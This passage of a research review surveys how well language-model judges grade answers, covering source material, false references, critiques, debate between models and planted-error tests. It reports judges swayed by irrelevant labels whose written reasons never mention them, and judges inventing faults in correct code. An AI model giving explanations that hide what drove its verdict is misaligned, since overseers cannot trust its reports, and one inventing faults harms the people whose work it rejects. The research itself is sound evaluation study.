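The researchers wrote down their predictions before running most of the experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the numerical threshold they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Outsiders can't verify this record, because it was in a private repository with no independent timestamp. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory. They had predicted the harm on news summaries, but the test on single-answer questions was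 exploratory.

Physics essays are another task with many acceptable answers. Yeadon and colleagues gave their judges five sets of student essays, ranging from weak to strong, with their average human marks. The judges' average error fell from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, but their ranking of the remaining work still had almost no correlation with the human ranking. The judges had learned from the examples what marks people usually give, and a judge that gave every essay the average mark would probably have done about as well. The test couldn't have shown much improvement in ranking anyway, because the human markers barely agreed about the order.

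### Source material mattered more than the choice of judge

Kumar and colleagues also tested how much the source document helps judges of different strength. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each decided whether 1,100 claims were true to a document. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash, but it scored lower without the document than Gemini Flash did with it.

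A stronger judge can sometimes catch an error from its own knowledge, but it can't detect that an answer contradicts a passage it wasn't given. Giving the judges the document clearly improved their ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones. The share of supported claims they wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%, and the balanced accuracies imply that they also caught more of the unsupported claims.

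Giving the judge the source helped much less in some other tasks. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, and from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue. For translations out of English, the source made the judge miss more errors. The researchers think it drew the judge's attention to the meaning and away from other faults in a language the judge reads less well.

The researchers then varied how they gave the source to a judge checking answers based on retrieved passages. "False alarms" here means mistaken complaints per error-free answer. The two groups of rows come from separate tests with different instructions.

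| Material the judge received | Marked errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 61% | 12.4 |
| Source for a different question | 76% | 20.9 |
| Correct source | 92% | 7.5 |
| | | |
| Full source, with stated requirements | 93% | 3.4 |
| Only the three sentences nearest each claim | 91% | 3.7 |
| Numbered sentences, with a citation for every complaint | 92% | 2.9 |

Giving the judge the source for a different question seems to have helped it find errors, but mostly led it to object to more text, and some of those objections happened to fall on real errors. The judge needed only about a tenth of the correct source, as long as it got the part that concerned the claims.

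Requiring the judge to give a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms and barely increased missed errors. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging did not help. On long summaries, it lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful.

The figures for errors found depend on how the researchers matched the judge's complaints to human annotations. Usually a small language model decided whether a complaint described the marked error. By this method, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found in a larger sample from 65% to 91%. But when the researchers credited any complaint that quoted the faulty text, whatever its reason, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it. A judge without the source complains about so much text that it quotes most of the errors by chance. The results on the 1,100 claims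 don't have this problem, because there the judge gave a verdict that could be compared directly with a human label.

### What happens when a system acts on uninformed feedback

A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, but it can do more damage when a model revises its work in response. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions that contained 1,664 requirements, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A judge criticised each response, the model that wrote it revised it, and a program checked which requirements the revision met. This is some of the study's strongest evidence because the program didn't depend on any judge's opinion.

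The table shows the share of requirements met and the results for two other tasks. In the instruction and arithmetic tasks, the uninformed judge saw only the response. In the question-answering task, it saw the question but not the source.

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
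| From an uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| From a program that knew the failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Feedback from the uninformed judge led the models to fix 90 requirements they had missed and break 331 they had met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had objected to something that was already right. The rest were side effects of other edits. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, and to 68% after three.

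Developers rarely hide the whole task from a judge. More often, the judge sees the user's request but not the rules in the system's hidden instructions. The researchers imitated this by removing the specific requirements from each request. Acting on the judge's feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points, and two reruns gave almost the same result. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the responses worse in all three tasks when it judged without the necessary material.

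The benefit of informed feedback was less consistent, since a judge that has the source still has to use it well. With Gemini as the judge, the gains were small, and arithmetic got slightly worse. With Haiku as the judge, results improved by 7 points on requirements, 16 on questions and 6 on arithmetic.

### When the reference is false

Yeadon and colleagues also gave their physics judges false solutions, which a model had made by changing the correct answer, for example by doubling it or reversing its sign. The judges' average error rose to between 0.22 and 0.38, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 when they had no solution. In five cases, including calculations and derivations with several steps, every model gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks.

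Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, seem to have found the opposite. They replaced the correct references for four sets of factual questions with false ones and told 13 judges to grade answers against the false ones. Many judges rejected answers that matched the false reference. In one case, the reference and the answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but the judge rejected the answer because the real enemy is Shere Khan.

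The detailed results help explain the apparent conflict. This table covers one of the four sets, with false references drawn at random from other questions. A judge that always followed the reference would score 100% in both columns.

| Judge | Rejected true answers that contradicted the false reference | Accepted false answers that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 50% |
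| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 65% | 75% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 84% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 99% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rejected most true answers that contradicted the reference, as the physics judges often did. But GPT-4o also rejected most false answers that matched the reference, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. The physics study couldn't reveal whether its judges would reject false answers that matched the reference, because GPT-3.5's answers would rarely have matched a deliberately false solution.

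The physics judges didn't follow the false solutions completely either. Their average error on answers that deserved full marks was about 0.29 to 0.60, so these answers still received about 40% to 71% of the marks. This also explains why the judges' ranking of the answers stayed fairly similar to the human ranking, since a judge that only compared answers with the false solution would have given almost nothing to right and wrong answers alike.

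The judge's confidence in its own answer also seems to matter. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the problem almost disappeared when the replacement reference matched what the judge already believed, and it was smaller for facts that change quickly. The physics judges had to give a mark without any written working, so they may often have been unsure of the correct number. A doubled number also looks more believable than a film actor in place of a tiger. With plausible false references, GPT-4o accepted 71% of the matching answers, up from 27%. No experiment has varied these factors within the physics task, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

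Newer models may follow references more closely. Lee and colleagues conclude that all the judges were substantially affected, but GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points in any of the eight tests. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. Qwen models that reasoned before answering did better than versions of the same size that didn't, and by a wide margin at 30 billion parameters. The physics judges tended to rely on the solution, which may be because most of them were newer than the judges in this study.

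Instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy from 37 to 23 points on the questions in the table. Asking it to reason step by step helped when the false reference was plausible but hurt when it was absurd, because GPT-4o used the extra reasoning to argue for the answer it had learned in training.

When the reference conflicts with what the judge remembers, it isn't always clear which the judge should follow. If the shop extends its return period for opened headphones from 14 to 30 days, a judge that remembers the old policy should follow the new reference. But if someone typed "40 days" by mistake, a judge that follows the reference will accept wrong replies. The judge can't reliably tell an update from a mistake using the reference alone, so a developer may do better to have it report the conflict for a person to resolve.

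### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A correct reference answer can still lead a judge to reject other correct answers, because it doesn't show how much an answer may differ from it. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, a judge with the official answers wrongly rejected 15% of the correct answers and wrongly accepted 3% of the incorrect ones. It sometimes rejected an answer that was consistent with the official one but less specific.

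Judges also differ in what they accept as a match, even when they have the same correct answer. In a check of 100 mathematics answers, *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 10% and no misses for GPT-4o, but a miss rate of 15% and no false alarms for Gemma-2-27B. Every error concerned units, such as whether to accept "12" when the answer is "12 metres". A short rule about units and rounding would address this.

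Incomplete lists of accepted answers are harder to fix. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 624 answers to general-knowledge questions. A judge that relied on the reference lists made 5 misses and 66 false alarms, mostly where the lists were incomplete. In one group, the dataset marked 26 factually correct answers wrong. Judges with only the references scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while judges with retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

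The researchers then built a grader, FactForm, that looks for evidence when an answer doesn't match the reference. A model searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer can't influence what it finds. It then writes a short factual note. The judge accepts an answer that matches the reference unless it contains an important false statement. Otherwise it generally follows the note, but if an answer differs from the reference and the note doesn't show whether it is correct, the judge uses its own knowledge.

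Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on new answers, 400 of which people had checked against the facts. They fixed the method and criteria for success in advance. The table compares FactForm with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts from the references alone.

| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average score for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| References only | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.92 |

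FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers but passed more wrong ones. It was still better at telling them apart, by a measure that doesn't depend on the pass mark. A randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 98.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the best judge that used only references. A developer who mainly wants to avoid passing wrong answers might still choose the stricter judge, or raise FactForm's pass mark.

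### When the answer key is the weaker party

Strong models now reveal mistakes in experts' reference answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examines 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the collection that Vaugrante and Hagendorff used to test longer prompts. In one run, the grader rejected the model's answers to 98 questions. A review attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark, 8 to the model and 4 to the grader. After the researchers removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79%. A better judging prompt could have fixed only the 4 grading errors.

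In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided AI judges by collecting 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and rewriting them so that each answer could be checked numerically. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. An automated analysis of the answers later showed that two problems had left some conventions unspecified, so the researchers extended the answer key to accept the different conventions models had chosen.

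The stronger the model, the more likely it is that a mismatch with the answer key comes from an error in the key. Suppose the key is right for 95% of problems and its errors are independent of the model's. If the model is right half the time, only about 5% of mismatches are cases where the model is right and the key is wrong. If the model is right 98% of the time, about 71% are. Checking the key whenever a strong model disagrees with it is therefore worthwhile, at least on hard questions where experts also make mistakes.

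### Judges that write their own reference

Often there is no answer key, and the judge has to write its own reference, as GPT-4 did in 2023. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judges. Each judge answered a question on its own, then used its answer as the reference when assessing another model's. For comparison, the same judges assessed answers using ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

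Under ordinary reasoning, knowing the right answer didn't reliably help a judge recognise a wrong one. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, every judge called answers correct 11 to 22 percentage points too often. Even strong judges accepted many wrong answers to questions they had solved correctly themselves. When the prompt included the judge's own answer, its verdict depended much more on whether it had solved the problem.

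Judges that could answer more than about half of the MMLU Pro questions correctly did better with a self-written reference than with ordinary reasoning. Lin and colleagues don't expect the same cut-off to hold elsewhere. They measured success with an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from judges getting better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and how much came from judges becoming less lenient.

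A judge that accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own will reject correct answers to the questions it gets wrong. If it solves 90% of the questions, it will reject 10% of correct answers, and if it solves 50%, it will reject half. It will also accept a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake, and models often make the same mistakes.

Merely showing the judge the question may have a similar effect. When Kumar and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the question along with the answer, it flagged 54% of correct answers, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone. They suggest that the question led the judge to produce its own answer, which was often wrong, and reject any that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the researchers couldn't isolate the cause.

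Models often can't answer these questions from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 45% right without the source passages and 95% with them. A judge would probably write a far better reference for such questions if it could read the source first.

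## Does asking a judge to criticise before it decides help it find faults?

A judge with no reference answer has to find faults by itself, and developers often try to help by asking for criticism. They can ask the judge for a verdict alone, an explanation and then a verdict, or a list of faults and then a verdict. A list of faults can only support rejection, while an explanation can support either verdict. Developers can also have another model write a critique for the judge to read before it decides.

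A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, so the reasons it writes can change its verdict only if they come before it. A request for reasons may still affect a verdict that comes first, because the judge reads the whole prompt before it starts to write.

### Why criticism might help, and why it might hurt

Asking for criticism first might help because some judges accept solutions too readily. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), five AI judges decided whether another model's solutions were correct. When the judges saw only the problem and the solution, nearly four-fifths of the errors that Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-20B made on programming tasks came from accepting incorrect programs, even though most of the programs were correct. The other three judges' errors were split more evenly between accepting incorrect programs and rejecting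 correct ones.

A judge told to find faults may invent them, such as the complaint that the shop's reply left out its address. Telling a judge to be strict can have a similar effect. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models, of at most 14 billion parameters, judge answers to mathematics, science and general questions with the correct answers in view. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned before the verdict, apparently because its reasoning led it to reject correct answers. When it gave only a one-word verdict, its accuracy fell less, from 88.2% to 86.9%. Qwen3-14B, a stronger judge, lost no more than 0.2 percentage points either way.

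Criticism also can't expose a fault that the judge doesn't recognise as one. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive judge praised a bug in how a program handled intervals that touch. When asked to solve the task itself, the same model succeeded only once in three attempts, and its answers contained versions of the same mistake. A smaller, cheaper judge solved the task every time and was harder to fool.

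### Verdicts with and without reasons

Laddha and colleagues compared one-word verdicts with verdicts after step-by-step reasoning for 13 of their judges. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 were more accurate with one-word verdicts. On general questions, 8 were more accurate when they reasoned first, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one set of pronoun questions rose from 71% to 95%. The mathematics result may have little to do with reasoning, because the researchers prompted judges giving one-word verdicts to look only at the final answer, the same test the researchers used to decide whether an answer was correct.

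When a judge chooses between two responses, a program can read the choice from the probabilities the judge assigns to its first word, without the judge writing anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that in seven of ten conditions, this method's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy when the judge wrote first. This fits the earlier finding that judges given the correct answer did about as well when they reasoned less. The method fails when the judge would not have begun with a verdict, because the method then usually picks the response shown first.

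Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, directly compared judges that explained themselves before the verdict, after it, or not at all. The two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether medical and scientific answers met the items of a rubric. When they explained first, they rejected more bad answers than when they gave the verdict first, but also more good ones, as they would with a lower threshold for finding fault. Explaining first didn't make them more accurate overall, since putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings.

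Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train other models. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, putting the verdict before the explanation gave the best result, or tied for it, on all eight tests. With GPT-OSS-20B it did so on only four, and many of the differences were small. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it.

### Invented bugs in correct code

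Computer programs make it easier to count both kinds of error, because researchers can pair a working program with a broken version. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five judges more than 700 such pairs and asked whether each program did what its description required. Depending on the instructions, the judges gave only a verdict, a verdict followed by an explanation, or a verdict followed by an explanation and a corrected program.

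The table shows results for MBPP, the largest of the three sets, with more than 500 pairs. The first figure in each cell is the share of broken programs the judge accepted (misses), and the second is the share of working programs it rejected (false alarms).

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7% / 35.9% | 0% / 74.1% | near 0% / 87.9% |
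| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% / 58.5% | 6.9% / 55.7% | 5.4% / 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3% / 34.7% | 11.1% / 35.1% | 7.7% / 39.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 5.3% / 60.9% | 7.1% / 47.8% | 4.3% / 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% / 74.7% | 0.4% / 91.9% | 1.9% / 88.2% |

GPT-4o changed the most. Asking it for an explanation and a fix prevented at most 19 misses but added 267 false alarms, at least 14 for each additional broken program it caught. For Claude and Gemini, the longest prompt mainly moved the threshold for calling a program broken. Claude's d′, which measures how well it distinguishes broken programs from working ones, was about 1.3 under all three prompts, and Gemini's stayed between 1.6 and 1.7. Asking for an explanation alone had no consistent effect, and it made Mistral more lenient.

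All three prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanations themselves can't have caused the extra rejections, but the request for them apparently did. The longest prompt asked for reasons and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have led the judge to expect a fault. Most of the models are old, and newer ones may be less suggestible.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that the judges gave for rejecting working code. In nearly half (48%), the judge claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without a testable example. In another 14%, the judge relied on a requirement that the description didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Telling the judge to ignore minor matters isn't enough to fix the problem, because most of the invented faults would be serious if they were real.

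These prompts all asked for reasons after the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) comes closer to asking for a list of faults before the verdict, and includes a recent model. Its judges decided whether a set of evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was conflicting. They often picked a side when the evidence conflicted. The researchers had each judge list the evidence for and against the claim, then decide in a fresh conversation that included the list.

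When judges listed the evidence, they failed to report conflicts about half as often. But on one-sided evidence, the rate at which GPT-5.6 Terra reported conflicts that didn't exist rose from 9% to 20%. The researchers conclude that most of the apparent gain for their strongest judge came from reporting more conflicts whether or not they existed. The judges had to list evidence on both sides, which should have encouraged fault-finding less than listing only faults would.

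### A critique from another model

Developers can have one model criticise and another decide. OpenAI researchers tried an early version of this with people as the judges. In 2022 the judges read model-written critiques of summaries, and in 2024 they read critiques of computer code from a model trained as a critic. Elasky and colleagues recount that the critiques helped people find flaws, but the critics also invented problems. It is hard to get the real flaws without the invented ones, because a critic that reports every suspicion will usually find more real bugs and also report more false ones.

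Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic also helps an AI judge. A strong model (the proposer) solved a problem, and another instance of the same model (the critic) said whether it agreed and why. The critic was not required to find a fault. A weaker model then judged the solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution, so the critic did not reveal any hidden information.

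The table compares a judge that saw only the solution with one that also saw the critic's first statement. Each figure is a share of all solutions, with misses first and false alarms second.

| Judge | Critic | Problems | Solution only | Solution and critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 17.0% / 4.7% | 7.9% / 3.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 13.3% / 10.8% | 9.2% / 0.0% |
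| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 16.0% / 21.0% | 19.2% / 0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Code | 13.0% / 3.7% | 14.9% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 11.3% / 13.8% | 11.1% / 11.4% |

The first three judges became much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 65% of the wrong programs without the critique and about 30% with it, while its false alarms also fell slightly. Its d′ rose from about 1.1 to 2.2. Claude Opus 4.5 improved by almost eliminating false alarms, but its misses rose a little because the critique often described a solution as correct.

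The study's main comparison uses a different baseline, in which the proposer argues for its own solution and nobody replies. Against that baseline, a full debate reduced misses by 7 to 10 percentage points for the same three judges and hardly changed false alarms. Some of that gain only undoes harm from the proposer's argument. On puzzles, hearing the proposer alone had raised Opus 4.5's miss rate from 16.0% to 27.7%, and the debate brought it down to 18.5%.

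Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Among the three judges that improved, letting the two sides reply to each other changed at most 6% of verdicts, so a developer can skip the rebuttals.

### When the critique is worth having

Elasky and colleagues found that a critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held for the two judges that didn't improve. Five pairs of models are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions or to be sure that the pattern holds in general.

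The first condition suggests a simpler option, which is to use the critic as the judge. Accuracy here is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. On code, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.66 when it saw only the solution and 0.85 when it also saw a critique from Qwen3.5-122B. The larger model scored 0.80 as a judge without a critique and 0.85 with one from another run of the same model. Most of the benefit therefore came from the stronger model's judgment, though a separate round of criticism still helped.

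*SLMJury* offers further evidence that criticism between peers helps judges little. Laddha and colleagues had groups of three judges give verdicts, criticise one another and revise. No group was as accurate as its best member alone, and the best group of different models fell 3.3 points short. A judge that was confident but wrong could lead a correct one to change its verdict.

On the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' written reasoning and classify what the judges had done. By its classification, GPT-OSS-20B had checked the solution for itself in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the solution, but in 16% when it also saw a critique. The three judges that improved had checked the solution in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. No person verified these classifications, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact figures.

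In one case, a program gave the wrong output when its input was 0, and the critic pointed this out. GPT-OSS-20B replied with a table that wrongly showed the program handling 0 correctly, and cited a special rule that wasn't in the code. It accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Judges also accepted wrong solutions for different reasons on puzzles and code. In 89% to 100% of wrong acceptances on puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and confirmed that the solution followed it, without testing whether the rule was right. On code, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B mostly repeated claims from the discussion as if they had checked them. A useful critique of a puzzle solution therefore offers a competing rule or a grid that the proposer's rule can't explain, and a useful critique of code gives an input on which the program fails.

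### Telling the judge to be sceptical

The main judging prompt in the debate study told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example themselves. This sometimes led them to report faults that didn't exist. Qwen3.5-35B rejected a correct program, which both the proposer and the critic had endorsed, because of a supposed indexing bug. The line just above the one it flagged already prevented that bug.

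The researchers then removed these and some related instructions. When the judges saw only the solution, Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.75, but GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 0.79 to 0.72, perhaps partly because more of its verdicts were in a format that the program couldn't read. When Qwen3.5-35B also saw a critique, removing the instructions hardly changed its score.

Elasky and colleagues think the sceptical instructions had made Qwen3.5-35B reject correct solutions, but this can explain only part of the improvement, because eliminating every false alarm would have raised its score only to about 0.71. The judge must also have caught more wrong programs under the simpler prompt. The deleted text had told it to lean towards "correct" when in doubt and to reject a program only if it could give a specific input that made the program fail, which may have caused many of its misses. A long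 prompt can contain some instructions that make a judge too quick to reject programs and others that make it too quick to accept them, so a developer needs to test such instructions separately.

### Do written reasons show what drove the verdict?

One reason to ask a judge for an explanation is that a person can read it and see how the judge decided. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether explanations do show this by adding irrelevant labels to the texts being judged. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two answers to everyday questions, or the better of two short stories, and gave a brief reason. The prompt stated, for example, that one answer dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, or that a human expert had written one of them. The researchers then swapped the labels and left the texts unchanged.

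GPT-4o chose the first answer to a question 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and 42% when it had the 1950 label. Gemini's choices moved by 16 points in the same test. On stories, Gemini chose the first one 83% of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the other to a language model, and 61% when the labels were reversed.

Neither judge gave a label as a reason in any of the roughly 3,400 explanations produced across all the tests. They wrote about clarity, completeness and style instead, so someone reading a single explanation could not have told that the label mattered.

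The judges wrote these reasons after the verdict, so they could only justify a choice already made. The study doesn't show whether reasons written first would have been more honest. They might not have been, since in the earlier test of stated consequences, DeepSeek-R1-32B reasoned before its verdict but never mentioned the consequences that had made it more lenient.

A judge can also reach the right verdict without finding the fault. In the debate study, Claude Opus classified 30% to 75% of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections as lucky, depending on the format, because Qwen3-4B hadn't done the work to justify them. These rejections still count as successes if only misses are counted. But if a model uses the judge's explanation to revise its work, a correct rejection made for the wrong reason may do as much harm as the uninformed criticism that led models to break requirements they had already met.

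### Why false alarms are hard to count

The experiments on criticism depend on knowing which outputs are sound, which is often less certain than it appears from the labels. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted errors by changing one fact in a set of source passages, such as turning a 48% rise in attendance into 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions from the altered passages. The same three models then judged the answers against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

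The automatic labels marked an answer as defective only if it repeated the planted error, so a flag on any other answer looked like a false alarm. By that count, the judges raised 209 false alarms, or 19% of their verdicts on answers that avoided the planted error.

A human reviewer then examined 25 of these flags and confirmed none as false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had caught a real error other than the planted one, in 2 the label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. For example, one answer avoided the planted error about the SEC, the US financial regulator, but credited the SEC with a lease-accounting rule that the sources attributed to another body.

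The judges may still have raised some false alarms. Even in a random sample, finding none among 25 flags would be compatible with a true share of up to about 12%, and this sample wasn't random. Only one person reviewed the cases, applying a strict standard for what the sources supported. Most of the 209 flags concerned answers that refused to commit or reported conflicting evidence, and another reviewer might judge those differently. Still, the apparent false-alarm rate of 19% is probably far too high.

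Tests for computer code can be wrong too, although they seem more objective. Elasky and colleagues used AI models to review BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, and flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. In one task, the program had to produce a series of values between two dates, including both dates. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but the official test required nine. If a judge had accepted a program that produced ten values, it would have been correct according to the task description, but the benchmark would have recorded that it missed a fault.

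Some of the false alarms in Jin and Chen's experiment may have a similar cause, because MBPP often describes a task in a single sentence that leaves details open. These vague descriptions probably don't explain why GPT-4o rejected so many more working programs when it had to give reasons for its verdict, since the programs and descriptions were the same under every prompt, but they may have given it more to object to.

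A developer comparing a critique prompt with a plain one needs someone to check a sample of the errors each prompt flags. Otherwise, a prompt that finds real errors missing from the labels will look as bad as one that invents errors.

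## Do instructions help judges catch subtle failures?

Researchers can test this by adding a known fault to a good answer and checking whether the verdict changes. For the shop, they would take a reply that correctly gives the limit for opened headphones as 14 days, change the number to 30, and have the judge score both versions separately. The two versions are otherwise identical, including any other mistakes, so if altered replies consistently score lower, the judge is responding to the fault.

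The test needs a control because some judges change their scores after almost any edit. Researchers therefore also make harmless edits, such as paraphrases, and count how often the score changes. Instructions make a judge better at telling faults from harmless edits only if they widen the gap between its responses to the two.

### Planted errors in 2024

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used this design on a large scale. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 questions and damaged its own answers in 22 ways, such as changing 1987 to 1887, using the wrong formula or ignoring the requested format. Students checked every damaged answer and kept the 1,884 that deserved a lower score. The researchers also collected 516 harmless edits.

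The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, left its score unchanged. A good judge would have low figures in the first four columns and a high one in the last.

| Guidance | Long-form writing | Facts | Following instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, score only | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 83% |
| Plain prompt, explanation first | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
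| Rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| Relevant quality named | 83% | 74% | 75% | 43% | 96% |
| Quality named, with rubric | 86% | 76% | 77% | 37% | 97% |
| Reference answer (share given full marks) | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

The rubric seems to have made the judge worse. With the rubric, the judge left the score unchanged for 85% of the damaged long-form answers, compared with 57% with the plain prompt. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that extra criteria may make a judge more thorough without helping it detect subtle errors.

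The results for harmless edits suggest instead that the rubric mainly made scores change less often, whether or not anything was wrong. Harmless edits changed 29% of scores under the plain prompt and only 4% with the rubric. If every changed score counts as a flag, d′ for long-form writing is about 0.4 under the plain prompt and 0.7 with the rubric. For facts, it rises from about 0.5 to 1.1. Balanced accuracy is nearly the same for writing (0.57 and 0.56) and slightly higher with the rubric for the other three kinds of task. These calculations are rough, partly because a score that went up also counts as changed, but they give no reason to think that the rubric made the judge worse at telling flawed answers from sound ones.

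The coarse scoring scale probably contributed to the judge missing subtle failures. The rubric used a scale from 1 to 3, on which an answer with one wrong date can easily keep its score. When the researchers widened the scale to 1 to 5, the judge detected slightly more of the failures.

Guidance helped more clearly when the judge chose between the original and the damaged version. GPT-4 Turbo picked the original long-form answer 23% of the time when simply asked to explain and choose, and 36% of the time when the prompt named the quality to compare. Naming the quality also improved its accuracy on instruction following and reasoning, but made little difference on facts. The judge correctly called harmless edits equal almost as often as before, 71% of the time compared with 74%. General rules for judging did not produce similar gains, and they made the judge less accurate on facts.

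The reference answer was the original, undamaged text. The figures in that row count answers that received full marks, while the others count scores that stayed the same, so they aren't comparable. GPT-4 Turbo gave full marks far more often after harmless edits than after damage, so the reference clearly helped it tell them apart. Llama-3-70B was harsh to nearly everything. It gave full marks to no more than 5% of the damaged answers of any kind, but also to only 13% of the harmless edits.

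Some judges noticed a fault but didn't deduct anything for it. When a planted error hadn't changed the score, the researchers had another model check whether the judge's explanation mentioned the error. Sometimes it did, and in those cases a clearer instruction about how much to deduct for each fault might help. In most cases, though, the explanation didn't mention the error.

The judges in this study are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

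### Medical errors that leave the score unchanged

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors in medical answers and had newer judges score the answers. OpenAI's o3 wrote the answers, to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional (a version for clinicians' questions) and LiveMedBench (real cases collected from the internet). Two models then decided which of 13 kinds of error could fit each answer. A dosage error, for example, fits only an answer that recommends a drug.

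Another model inserted a single error without seeing the rubric. A program checked that the rest of the answer was unchanged, and a model checked that the altered answer read fluently and that the error could plausibly affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. If an answer failed either check, the researchers allowed one more attempt before discarding it. This produced more than 6,300 pairs of original and altered answers. GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.4, depending on the benchmark, scored both versions against the benchmark's rubric, one criterion at a time.

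Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 pairs from HealthBench, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The reviewers saw the changed words highlighted, so their answers don't measure how easily a reader would spot the errors.

| Planted error | Reviews that called it serious |
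|---|---|
| Wrong dosage | 100% |
| Wrong target or cut-off, such as a blood-pressure goal | 100% |
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 100% |
| Drug that is unsafe for this patient | 94% |
| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 94% |
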